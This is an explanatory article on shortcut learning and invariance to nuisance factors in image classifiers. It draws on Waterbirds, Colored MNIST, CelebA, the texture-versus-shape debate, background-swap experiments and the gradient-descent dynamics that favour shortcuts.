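# Do vision networks need explicit auxiliary signals to learn invariance to nuisance factors?

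## What are nuisance factors, invariance and auxiliary signals?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as the kind of bird in it. A nuisance factor is a property of the picture that can vary without changing the correct label, such as background, texture, lighting or viewpoint. For example, a gull should get the same label in fog or sunshine, over a lake or in a wood. The network trains on pairs of images and labels, which don't show which part of each image determines its label. If a nuisance factor and a label tend to occur together in the training images, the network can learn to predict the label from the nuisance factor, and it then fails on images where the two don't occur together. It is an open question whether a network can learn to ignore nuisance factors from images and labels alone or needs further information.

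Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from a standard bird collection and placed each one on a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird" and all other species are labeled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. According to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a later method, this set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

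The bird is the core feature here, the property that determines the label in every setting of interest (some papers call this the invariant or causal feature). The background is the nuisance factor. "Water means waterbird" is a shortcut, a decision rule that uses a nuisance factor because it predicts the label in the training data. This rule gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right. The other 240 are conflicting examples, images in which the nuisance factor predicts the wrong label.

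Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It searches for the network f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. In that average the conflicting examples have a weight of 5%, so an average can look excellent while they go badly. Researchers therefore split the data into groups, each holding the examples that share one label and one value of the nuisance, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. With ERM, Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% on average at test time and 60.0% in the worst group. (Their test set puts each kind of bird equally often on land and water, but the average weights the groups as the training set does.)

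### Invariance of the output and of the representation

A classifier that ignores the background is invariant to it. But "invariant" can refer to two conditions, and a network can meet one without the other.

One condition for invariance concerns the predictor's output. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) write X(z) for the input as it would have been had the nuisance taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. Their examples are texts, but the definition applies directly to images. For example, the predictor must give the same answer if the same gull appears in a forest instead of at a lake. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) defines invariance to an image transformation t as g(t(x)) = g(x) for every x.

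The other condition concerns the representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from the image and its last layer turns into a label. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a representation as invariant to a nuisance if the two are statistically independent. If the nuisance is the background, for example, seeing those numbers would not help someone guess what the background was.

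A network's output can be invariant to a nuisance factor even when its representation is not. Sevetlidis (2026) shows this in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*. If a network's output does not depend on the background, we can add a number that records the background to its representation and have the last layer ignore that number. The predictions and loss stay the same, but the representation now encodes the background. We therefore cannot establish that a representation is free of a nuisance factor by checking predictions alone, unless a further assumption rules out such additions. One sufficient assumption is that the last layer never maps two different representations to the same output.

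Sevetlidis also trained networks on Waterbirds, ten per method, and tested how well a linear classifier could predict the background from their representations. For ERM, the classifier was correct 88.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding a penalty that compresses the representation (a variational information bottleneck) reduced this to 85.5%. Worst-group accuracy also fell, from 59.0% to 54.5%, but it varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 8 to 12 points) that this drop means little. Still, the results give no sign that removing some background information made the networks more robust.

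A representation can also be independent of a nuisance factor without being invariant to it. Suppose an image has a left and a right half, each painted red or green by an independent coin toss, and the representation records only whether the halves match. The colour of the left half doesn't help predict whether they match, so the representation is independent of that colour. But switching the left half to the other colour always changes the representation. Veitch and colleagues therefore treat independence as necessary for an invariant output but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans (2023) go further in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, stating that passing a test of conditional independence implies nothing about how far a predictor is from being invariant.

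Independence from the nuisance factor can also be required either outright or given the label. In the Waterbirds training set, the bird predicts the background 95% of the time, so even a representation that contains only the bird carries information about the background. Requiring outright independence would force the network to discard some information about the bird. It makes more sense to require independence given the label, so that among waterbirds alone, the representation does not reveal the background. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) defines invariance in brains this way, giving the example that a signal for an apple's ripeness should not depend on its colour once ripeness is fixed. Veitch and colleagues derive the conditional requirement for data in which the label helps to cause the input. Waterbirds fits this case because its makers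 chose the bird and background first and then composed the picture from them. For some data in which the input causes the label, they derive outright independence instead, and the two requirements are generally incompatible.

A good predictor may not need even the right kind of independence from the nuisance. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) constructs a family of test distributions on which the best representation of the kind it studies depends on the nuisance. That representation performs at least as well as every nuisance-independent one on all the distributions, and strictly better on at least one. The accuracy of a fixed classifier depends only on its output, so the representation matters more when someone plans to put a new last layer on it.

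### Three training situations

How much a network can learn from images and labels depends on how strongly the nuisance factor and the label are correlated in training. The table shows three arrangements of the 4,795 training birds in Waterbirds, of which only the middle column is the real dataset.

| Group | Independent | Partly confounded (actual) | Fully confounded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 1,841 | 3,498 | 3,682 |
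| Landbird on water | 1,841 | 184 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 556 | 56 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 557 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

In the independent case the background doesn't help prediction, because the best guess is "landbird" whatever the scene, and that guess is right 77% of the time. Any improvement has to come from the bird, so ERM already encourages the network to use the core feature. But ERM doesn't have to remove the background from the representation, since storing an unused number doesn't raise the loss.

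In the partly confounded case, the labels contain only a little evidence against the shortcut. A pure background rule makes 240 errors and a perfect bird rule makes none, so the bird rule has the lower loss. But a large network can also remove those errors by keeping the shortcut and memorising the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM networks fitted even the smallest training groups almost perfectly and still had the weak worst-group result at test time. The evidence is weaker still when the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, because some examples then count against the core feature too. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, in general, images and labels cannot identify the invariant feature without an added assumption or added information.

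In the fully confounded case, the bird rule and the background rule fit every training image equally well, and more images of the same sort would not distinguish them. The rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the preference for some solutions over others that comes from the architecture, objective or training procedure rather than the data. A validation set drawn from the same source would not reveal the shortcut either, because it has no images in the two groups where the rules give different answers.

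### Colored MNIST, CelebA and effective robustness

Waterbirds is a friendly case in one respect: the bird predicts the label perfectly. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, designed Colored MNIST to be unfriendly. It starts from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1.
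2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. The shape of the digit now predicts the label only 75% of the time.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, flip the code with probability p, and colour the digit red for 1 and green for 0.

The value of p is 0.2 in one part of the training data, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test data. If the two training parts are equally large, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. Colour is right and shape is wrong in about 2,125 of every 10,000 training images, and the reverse holds in about 1,125. A predictor that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy, so a learner that minimises its average training error should prefer colour.

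CelebA contains about 200,000 real photographs of celebrity faces from the internet, with 40 attributes marked by paid annotators (*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, 2022). Sagawa and colleagues set up the usual task, in which the label is blond or not blond and the nuisance is the attribute "Male". The 162,770 training images include 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men (*HSFM*, 2026).

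*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing image representations, reports 68,261 men in CelebA. Of these, 66,874 are not blond, and neither are 71,629 of the women. The confounding is therefore lopsided, since 98% of men are not blond but only 24% of women are blond. This makes CelebA a different test from Waterbirds, beyond the change from birds to faces. *HSFM* also uses a trimmed version of CelebA that is closer to Waterbirds, with 5,000 images in each of the two large groups and 100 in each of the two conflicting ones.

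Whether a property is a nuisance depends on the task. *SwordBench*, for example, makes "Male" the target. Its training data also comes close to full confounding, since 99.96% of the 6,642 faces with a moustache are male, which leaves about three exceptions. But that is the only nearly empty group. There are more than 60,000 men without a moustache, enough for a moustache detector to learn that being male does not imply having one.

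Measuring worst-group accuracy requires test images whose group is known. When nobody has recorded the nuisance, researchers instead use out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, meaning accuracy on data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. But models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy, so a high OOD score may reflect general skill rather than invariance. Effective robustness corrects for this by fitting a curve β that predicts OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy across a set of reference models, then computing A(OOD) − β(A(ID)) for the new model. If models with 80% in-distribution accuracy typically get 60% on the shifted data, a model that gets 80% and 68% has an effective robustness of 8 points. This value depends on the choice of reference models and doesn't show which nuisance the model has stopped using.

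### Kinds of auxiliary signal

An auxiliary signal is any information beyond image-label pairs that helps separate core features from nuisance factors. Four kinds are common, listed here roughly in order of how much a person must already know about the nuisance to provide them.

- Metadata such as the time or place of a photograph. Lin and colleagues point out that this is often cheap and available for every input, for instance the coordinates of a satellite image. It helps only if the link between nuisance and label changes with time or place.
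- Environment labels. An environment, or domain, is a part of the data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one camera. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of cows that stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The label does not name the pasture as the nuisance, but it shows that the link between cow and pasture is unstable.
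- Paired views: two images of the same object in which the nuisance differs and the label does not.
- Labels of the nuisance itself, such as "water" or "land" for every training image. These let one form the groups directly. Sagawa and colleagues' method needs them in training but not at test time.

This is not a strict order of power. Nuisance labels support only the statistical kind of test, whereas a pair shows directly what the same object looks like with the nuisance changed. Under full confounding, the nuisance label repeats the class label and adds no information, while a single pair with the same bird on both backgrounds supplies an example from a missing group.

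Auxiliary signals can also come from the data used to tune a method. A method that trains without nuisance labels still uses them if its settings are chosen by worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds within each class, unlike the training set, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on a skewed set could be harder and noisier. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, kept the skew in their validation data and found that the scarcity of conflicting examples made model selection unreliable.

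It is harder to say whether augmentation and architectures with a built-in symmetry count as "explicit" signals. Augmentation alters training images (by cropping, flipping or recolouring) while keeping their labels, and the design of a symmetric architecture determines how it responds to a shift or rotation. Sevetlidis groups both with auxiliary losses and multiple environments, as structure beyond supervised prediction. *ZIN* separates inductive bias from additional information but says researchers should be open about either. *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (2019) uses annotation as the criterion. Its method needs no labels of nuisance factors, though it does add a reconstruction loss and limits on what each part of the representation may carry.

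Augmentation can be considered an explicit signal because someone has to choose the transformation. Random recolouring would remove the shortcut in Colored MNIST, but it would ruin a task in which colour was the label. On the other hand, nobody annotates anything, and the same crops and flips are used on one dataset after another regardless of its particular nuisance. Each argument seems right for some augmentations. A useful test is whether the designer would have chosen differently if the nuisance had been different. Recolouring digits because colour is the known problem passes that test and counts as an auxiliary signal. Routine cropping is closer to an inductive bias, as is a general-purpose symmetry in the architecture. Generic choices also may not produce invariance to the nuisance at hand. When Sevetlidis added a penalty for changes under augmentation to the Waterbirds training, the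 background remained as readable from the representation as before, at 89.3% against 88.7%.

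## Do trained vision networks rely on texture and background?

Most of the evidence on this question concerns networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Sagawa and colleagues set how often each background accompanies each class in Waterbirds, but nobody controlled how often textures or backgrounds accompany classes in ImageNet, so both are partly confounded with class, to an unknown degree. Texture is also less clearly a nuisance than background. A leopard's spots are part of the leopard, so a network that recognises leopards by their spots isn't making the same mistake as one that recognises gulls by the lake behind them.

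Someone who claims that a network "uses texture" may mean any of these:

- The network *encodes* texture. A simple classifier, called a probe, can read the texture from the network's internal representation.
- The network *prefers* texture. When shape and texture indicate different classes, its answer follows the texture.
- The network *relies on* texture. Its accuracy falls when the texture is gone.

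A network can favour texture over shape when the two conflict, even if it doesn't rely on texture. For example, if a network recognises cats equally well from their fur or their outline alone, removing the fur doesn't lower its accuracy, so it doesn't rely on fur. But it may still classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant.

### Which cue wins in a conflict

The elephant-skinned cat comes from the cue-conflict test, the best-known experiment in this literature. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only the pictures that all four test networks classified correctly. They used style transfer, an algorithm that gives one picture the surface statistics of another, to make 1,280 images with the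 shape of one class and the texture of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of the 16 categories. The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small learned filters.

The score, called shape bias, is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images scored 81%.

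Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, where the networks did much worse than people. But these pictures look unlike anything in ImageNet, so the failure might only show that the networks perform poorly on unfamiliar images. Images with conflicting shape and texture, made by style transfer, are a better test because their statistics are closer to those of photographs.

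BagNets show why a network might not need overall shape. They can only combine evidence from small windows of the image, without using how the windows are arranged. With windows of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet put the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 86.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, the figure was 70.0%. Local detail is evidently enough to do well on ImageNet, although this doesn't establish that ordinary networks use the same strategy.

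AlexNet and ResNet-50 can learn to classify images by shape, so their architecture alone does not explain their preference for texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained both networks on ambiguous images, with either the shape or the texture as the label. One set consisted of Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

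Hermann and colleagues then varied how networks were trained on ImageNet. The usual augmentation takes a random crop of each photograph, which can cover as little as 8% of its area and often cuts off part of the object's outline. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise to the random-crop baseline instead raised it to 36.1%. Also requiring crops to cover at least 64% of the image raised it to 48.7%, and stronger augmentation with longer training raised it to 62.2%. Over these changes, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Other training objectives and architectures had smaller effects, and none produced a majority of shape choices.

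These augmentations are arguably auxiliary signals, since Hermann and colleagues chose them with texture bias in mind. Random cropping, a generic choice, pushed the networks toward texture. Probes could still recover shape from the networks' later layers, even when the final decision followed texture.

### Objections to the conflict images

The cue-conflict test became the standard measure of texture bias, and for years few people questioned the images themselves. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the procedure:

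1. The "texture" isn't only texture. Style transfer also carries over colour and pieces of shape, such as contours and parts of silhouettes, so an answer that matches the texture class may have come from one of these.
2. Style transfer covers the whole image, including the background, with the texture, while the shape occupies only part of it. CNNs add up local evidence across the image, so the texture class gets more of it.
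3. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette. This may have nudged them toward shape, particularly when they were unsure.

The first two could make networks look more texture-biased than they are, and the third could make people look more shape-biased.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured how recognisable the images are. When 88 participants classified single images, their agreement on the texture was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.73 for shape. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose from all their labels, their top answer matched the texture more often than the shape (21% against 4%), but about three quarters of the answers matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and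 networks.

Kim and colleagues also object to measuring shape bias as a ratio, because a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A rising score may therefore mean only that the model has become worse at texture. This objection doesn't undermine Hermann and colleagues' result, because they reported shape and texture matches separately. Between their first and last ResNet-50, the share of answers matching the shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, while the share matching the texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

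As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as the hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as the strawberry. The score depends on how highly a model ranks the right label among all its labels. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Both numbers could be right, because the new images isolate each cue. The new score therefore compares how well a network uses each kind of cue, and doesn't show which one it would follow if they conflicted.

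### What happens when a cue is removed

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the blocks, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose blocks were about 37 pixels wide. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping most edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

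Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from an alphabetical list of category names instead of icons. They could also press a button to answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The "modern" ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but a newer training recipe.

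| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |

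This shows that a standard CNN does not rely on texture alone. Shuffling blocks leaves fine surface patterns almost intact, so a network that used only those patterns should lose very little of its accuracy, but the standard ResNet-50 lost 72%. The table is also evidence against a fixed architectural limit, since the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy with a different training recipe, up from 28%. Burgert and colleagues suggest that stronger regularisation, better augmentation and longer training explain the improvement, though they didn't test these separately. Some modern augmentations also resemble the suppression (Cutout, for instance, blanks out part of an image), so the newer network may have done better partly because it was trained on similarly damaged images.

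A suppression test does not put cues in conflict, so it does not refute the preference that Geirhos and colleagues measured. Much of the contrast with human vision also remains. A standard ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy when its input is nine large blocks in the wrong order, which suggests that most of the information it needs is within the blocks. Part of the dispute is about whether a fragment 40 pixels wide, such as an eye or a section of wheel, counts as shape or texture. Burgert and colleagues count it as local shape. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and allow it to contain small shapes, so a picture of many bottles side by side is a "bottle texture". Under either definition, the standard network depends heavily on local structure.

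The comparison between columns is weaker than the comparison between rows. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, bilateral filtering left about half of the texture (0.52 of the original score), while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape (0.18). A larger loss after shuffling could simply mean that shuffling removed more of the shape than filtering removed of the texture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to measure damage to texture and damage to shape on the same scale. They describe each image with fixed, handcrafted features and compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. They define the damage done by an alteration as 1 − J_altered/J_clean. They then compared blur, which suppresses texture, with a smooth warping of the image, which suppresses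 shape. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

This doesn't establish that the networks rely more on texture, because Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the scale. In their pilot study, which used a single pair of settings and no matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more from blur than from warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% under blur and 72% under warping. Blur also destroys some shape, reducing one of the two shape measures to 0.57 of its original value. The choice of alteration therefore seems to matter at least as much as the matching. The damage scale may also be biased, because handcrafted features could be more sensitive to one alteration than the other for reasons unrelated to the categories.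 The safest reading is that ImageNet CNNs rely on both texture and shape, and that there is no good way yet to tell which they rely on more.

There may be no general answer, because reliance varies with the training data. In *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2021) trained some networks to tell pigs from cats, dogs and lions, and others to tell pigs from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions. Hair distinguishes pigs only from the second set of animals. Weakening the pigs' texture reduced recognition more in the networks trained on that set. Burgert and colleagues found that reliance also varies across fields. ResNet-50s trained from scratch on medical images relied more on colour than those trained on ordinary photographs, and ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. The texture of a field in a satellite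 image is arguably the core feature, so removing a network's reliance on it would be a mistake.

### Can networks use the arrangement of parts?

Shape bias can rise because a network gets worse at using texture, and shuffling an image damages it as well as rearranging it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems with pairs of images made from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches depict a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A diffusion model (an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step) makes each pair by removing noise from both arrangements at once, so that each patch fits into both pictures.

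A model scores on a pair only if it classifies both images correctly, so random guessing among nine categories would succeed on 1 pair in 81. BagNets stayed near that level, as expected if passing the test requires using the arrangement.

Scores varied widely across 86 models, even between models with similar ImageNet accuracy. A vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them) scored 23.6% after ordinary training on labels, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images with text, scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were 76.4% and 75.0%. The published percentages fit a test of 72 pairs, one for each ordered pair of categories. On a test that small, a difference of a few points means little, but the 54-point gap between these two models is far too large to be noise.

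Training on stylised images, adversarial training (training on images with small perturbations designed to cause errors) and keeping only the most active units in each layer all increased shape bias substantially, but improved the anagram score little or not at all. Reducing a network's reliance on texture evidently doesn't make it recognise how parts fit together.

Doshi and colleagues also tested how DINOv2, a high-scoring transformer, does the task. When they let each patch in the middle layers use information only from patches at most one or two steps away, the score dropped sharply. When they instead blocked only those nearby patches, the score hardly changed. DINOv2's success on the anagrams therefore depends on long-range comparisons.

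Another test for shape is whether a network can separate an object from its surroundings when the textures are uninformative. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports such a test on 25 pretrained transformers. The researchers trained linear probes on natural photographs to classify each patch as object ("figure") or background ("ground"). They then applied the probes, without retraining, to versions of the photographs with both regions filled with random textures or colours. For several models, accuracy didn't fall. Most models trained with ImageNet labels lost substantially more accuracy, although their probes still beat a guess based on position alone.

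In tests of particular cues with artificial stimuli, the probes tended to classify a region as the object if it bulged outward or was surrounded by the other region. Both cues also influence human vision. The evidence that parallel edges had an effect was weaker, and symmetry had no clear effect. Probes on untrained networks did worse than the guess based on position, so the networks learn from data to separate the object from the background.

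The evidence so far concerns what networks encode. A probe can recover a bird's outline from a network even when the network's classification still depends on the water in the background. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) intervenes on transformers that learned to fill in missing parts of images. It traces the choice between local evidence and a general preference about shape to particular attention heads, the components that pass information between image patches. Changing those heads can shift the balance, which shows that they play a causal role in the network, though for a task other than naming objects.

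### Swapping and removing backgrounds

Reliance on background is easier to test than reliance on texture, because researchers can cut out an object and paste it onto a different background. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) does this with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. One version, Mixed-Same, places each object on a background from another image of its own class, and another, Mixed-Rand, uses a background from a random class. The difference in accuracy between them is called the background gap. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the gap excludes most of the accuracy lost to the damage this does to the image.

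The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on the full ImageNet and 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine broad classes. For a ResNet-50, it was 6.0 points in the first case (82.3% against 76.3%) and 14.3 in the second (89.9% against 75.6%). Xiao and colleagues checked whether finer classes or more images explained the smaller gap from full ImageNet training and found no evidence for either.

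The Mixed-Same control matters because comparing only original and swapped images would have made the whole drop in accuracy look like an effect of the background. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original photographs but 13.9 points lower on Mixed-Same, a loss more than twice its background gap.

On ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues also found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case over many backgrounds. Even the most effective insect background fooled a ResNet-50 on only 52% of the non-insect objects. They also estimated that the network needs the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly, counting each image it got right in the original and wrong in the Mixed-Rand version. But the Mixed-Rand background is usually misleading, so the network may be able to classify some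 of these images without their original background, as long as the new one doesn't mislead it.

Plain backgrounds can help separate these explanations. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025), a recent counterpart to ImageNet-9, places cut-out ImageNet objects on real scenes, on textures, and on white, black or noisy backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses similar controls, including noise with more power at coarse scales than at fine ones. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses ImageNet-9 itself and pairs Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand images only when the object and its position are the same in both. It then repeats the comparison with the background blanked out, to check that the result doesn't depend on the particular replacement background.

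*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) tests worst-case backgrounds. It combines 800 objects with 800 backgrounds from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It uses half of the classifiers to find the most harmful pairing of objects with backgrounds, and the other half to measure how much that pairing lowers accuracy compared with random ones, first on the same images and then on new ones. As the title states, a hard pairing transfers. Harmful backgrounds are therefore not just quirks of one network, which was a possible reading of the 87.5%.

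Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on Mixed-Rand, where the background is independent of the label. These networks scored about 15% when shown only backgrounds, close to the 11% expected by chance. They beat networks trained on the original photographs by 17.3 points on the Mixed-Rand test images, but did worse than them on unaltered photographs. Their accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with the same objects and different backgrounds. So ordinary training on labels was enough to remove most of the dependence on background once the confounding was gone. But to remove the confounding, Xiao and colleagues had to know where the object was in every training image, which is an auxiliary signal.

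## Why does training on labels alone favour shortcuts?

Networks trained on images with randomly swapped backgrounds lost most of their dependence on the background, so the dependence seems to come from training data in which background and label are correlated. But the correlation can't be the whole explanation. In Waterbirds, classifying by the bird gives a lower training loss than classifying by the background, so something in the training procedure must favour the background. Researchers usually suspect gradient descent, which changes the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The evidence below concerns partial confounding unless stated otherwise.

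### A worked example with two features

Suppose 100 training images are each labelled +1 or −1. The bird feature always equals the label. The background feature is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 95 images. Its larger scale reflects that backgrounds fill most of a picture. A linear classifier's output f is a weighted sum of the two features. The margin m is the label times f, so it is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is log(1 + e^(−m)).

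Let c be what the bird adds to the margin, and a what the background adds in a typical image. A typical image then has margin c + a and a conflicting one has c − a. Each image pulls on the weights with a force of 1/(1 + e^m), which is near 1 if the classifier is badly wrong and near 0 if it is confidently right. Starting from zero weights, training goes like this:

1. At first every margin is 0 and every image pulls with a force of 0.5. The average pull on the bird's weight is 0.5. On the background's weight it is 10 × (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 4.5, and each unit of that weight changes the output ten times as much. So a grows at a rate of 45 and c at a rate of 0.5.
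2. The background's weight stops growing when the 95 typical images and the 5 conflicting ones pull equally hard. With c still close to zero, this happens at a = ln 19, or about 2.94. The average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20. It is 0.05 on typical images and 3.00 on conflicting ones.
3. The pull on the bird's weight is now 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, less than a fifth of what it was. Half of it comes from the five conflicting images.
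4. The bird's contribution creeps up and the background's shrinks. They meet at about 1.8, and only then does the classifier start getting the conflicting images right. Getting there takes roughly a hundred times as long as fitting the background did.

Given enough training, gradient descent on data like these ends up close to the classifier with the largest margin, which here uses the bird alone. Learning the core feature slowly only delays the right answer, so a lasting shortcut must have some further cause.

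### Predictivity and availability

The background has an early advantage because of the factor of 10. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its *availability*. Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than the statistics alone would justify, such as its size in the image or how simple it is to compute.

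They built artificial datasets in which they could change one property without the other:

1. Draw a label, then one number for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each comes from a bell curve whose centre lies above or below zero, depending on the label. The distance from zero sets the predictivity, defined as the probability that the number's sign matches the label. For the core feature this was 0.9.
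2. Turn each number into a list of 100 numbers by multiplying it by a fixed random direction and an amplification factor. The amplification sets the availability.
3. Add the two lists to get the network's input.

An optional step makes a feature harder to extract by first passing it through random network layers. Hermann and colleagues trained on 3,200 examples and tested on a grid of 900 combinations of the shortcut and core features. They measured how much more closely a network's answers followed the shortcut than the core feature, then subtracted the same quantity for the statistically optimal classifier, because even that classifier may give the shortcut some weight in these data.

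When the shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, networks were biased toward a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 when it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The bias grew with network depth and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

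The pattern also held for images. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when it was the less predictive one. Hermann and colleagues also trained on Waterbirds images, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Showing less of the background or removing its colour raised that accuracy, so area and colour seem to help make backgrounds available.

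They also derived a rule for wide two-layer networks with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input). Under this rule, the network favours the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is now the amplification and μ is the distance of the bell curve's centre from zero. Predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 correspond to μ of 1.28 and 1.04, so the network would favour the less predictive feature if it were amplified only 1.24 times as much as the other. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and its derivation approximates the network and assumes that features vary little within a class.

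### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the effect in step 3 of the worked example, where frequent features use up the gradient from which the network could have learned rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a theory of networks trained with cross-entropy. In this theory, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the fully trained network's response to the second. In symbols, dz/d(s²) < 0, where s is the strength of the first feature and z is the response to the second.

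"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" proves that the stronger of two features can reduce how much a network learns of the weaker one. The proof assumes that the task has two classes, the network is so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights, the training examples mix the two features slightly, and the loss includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

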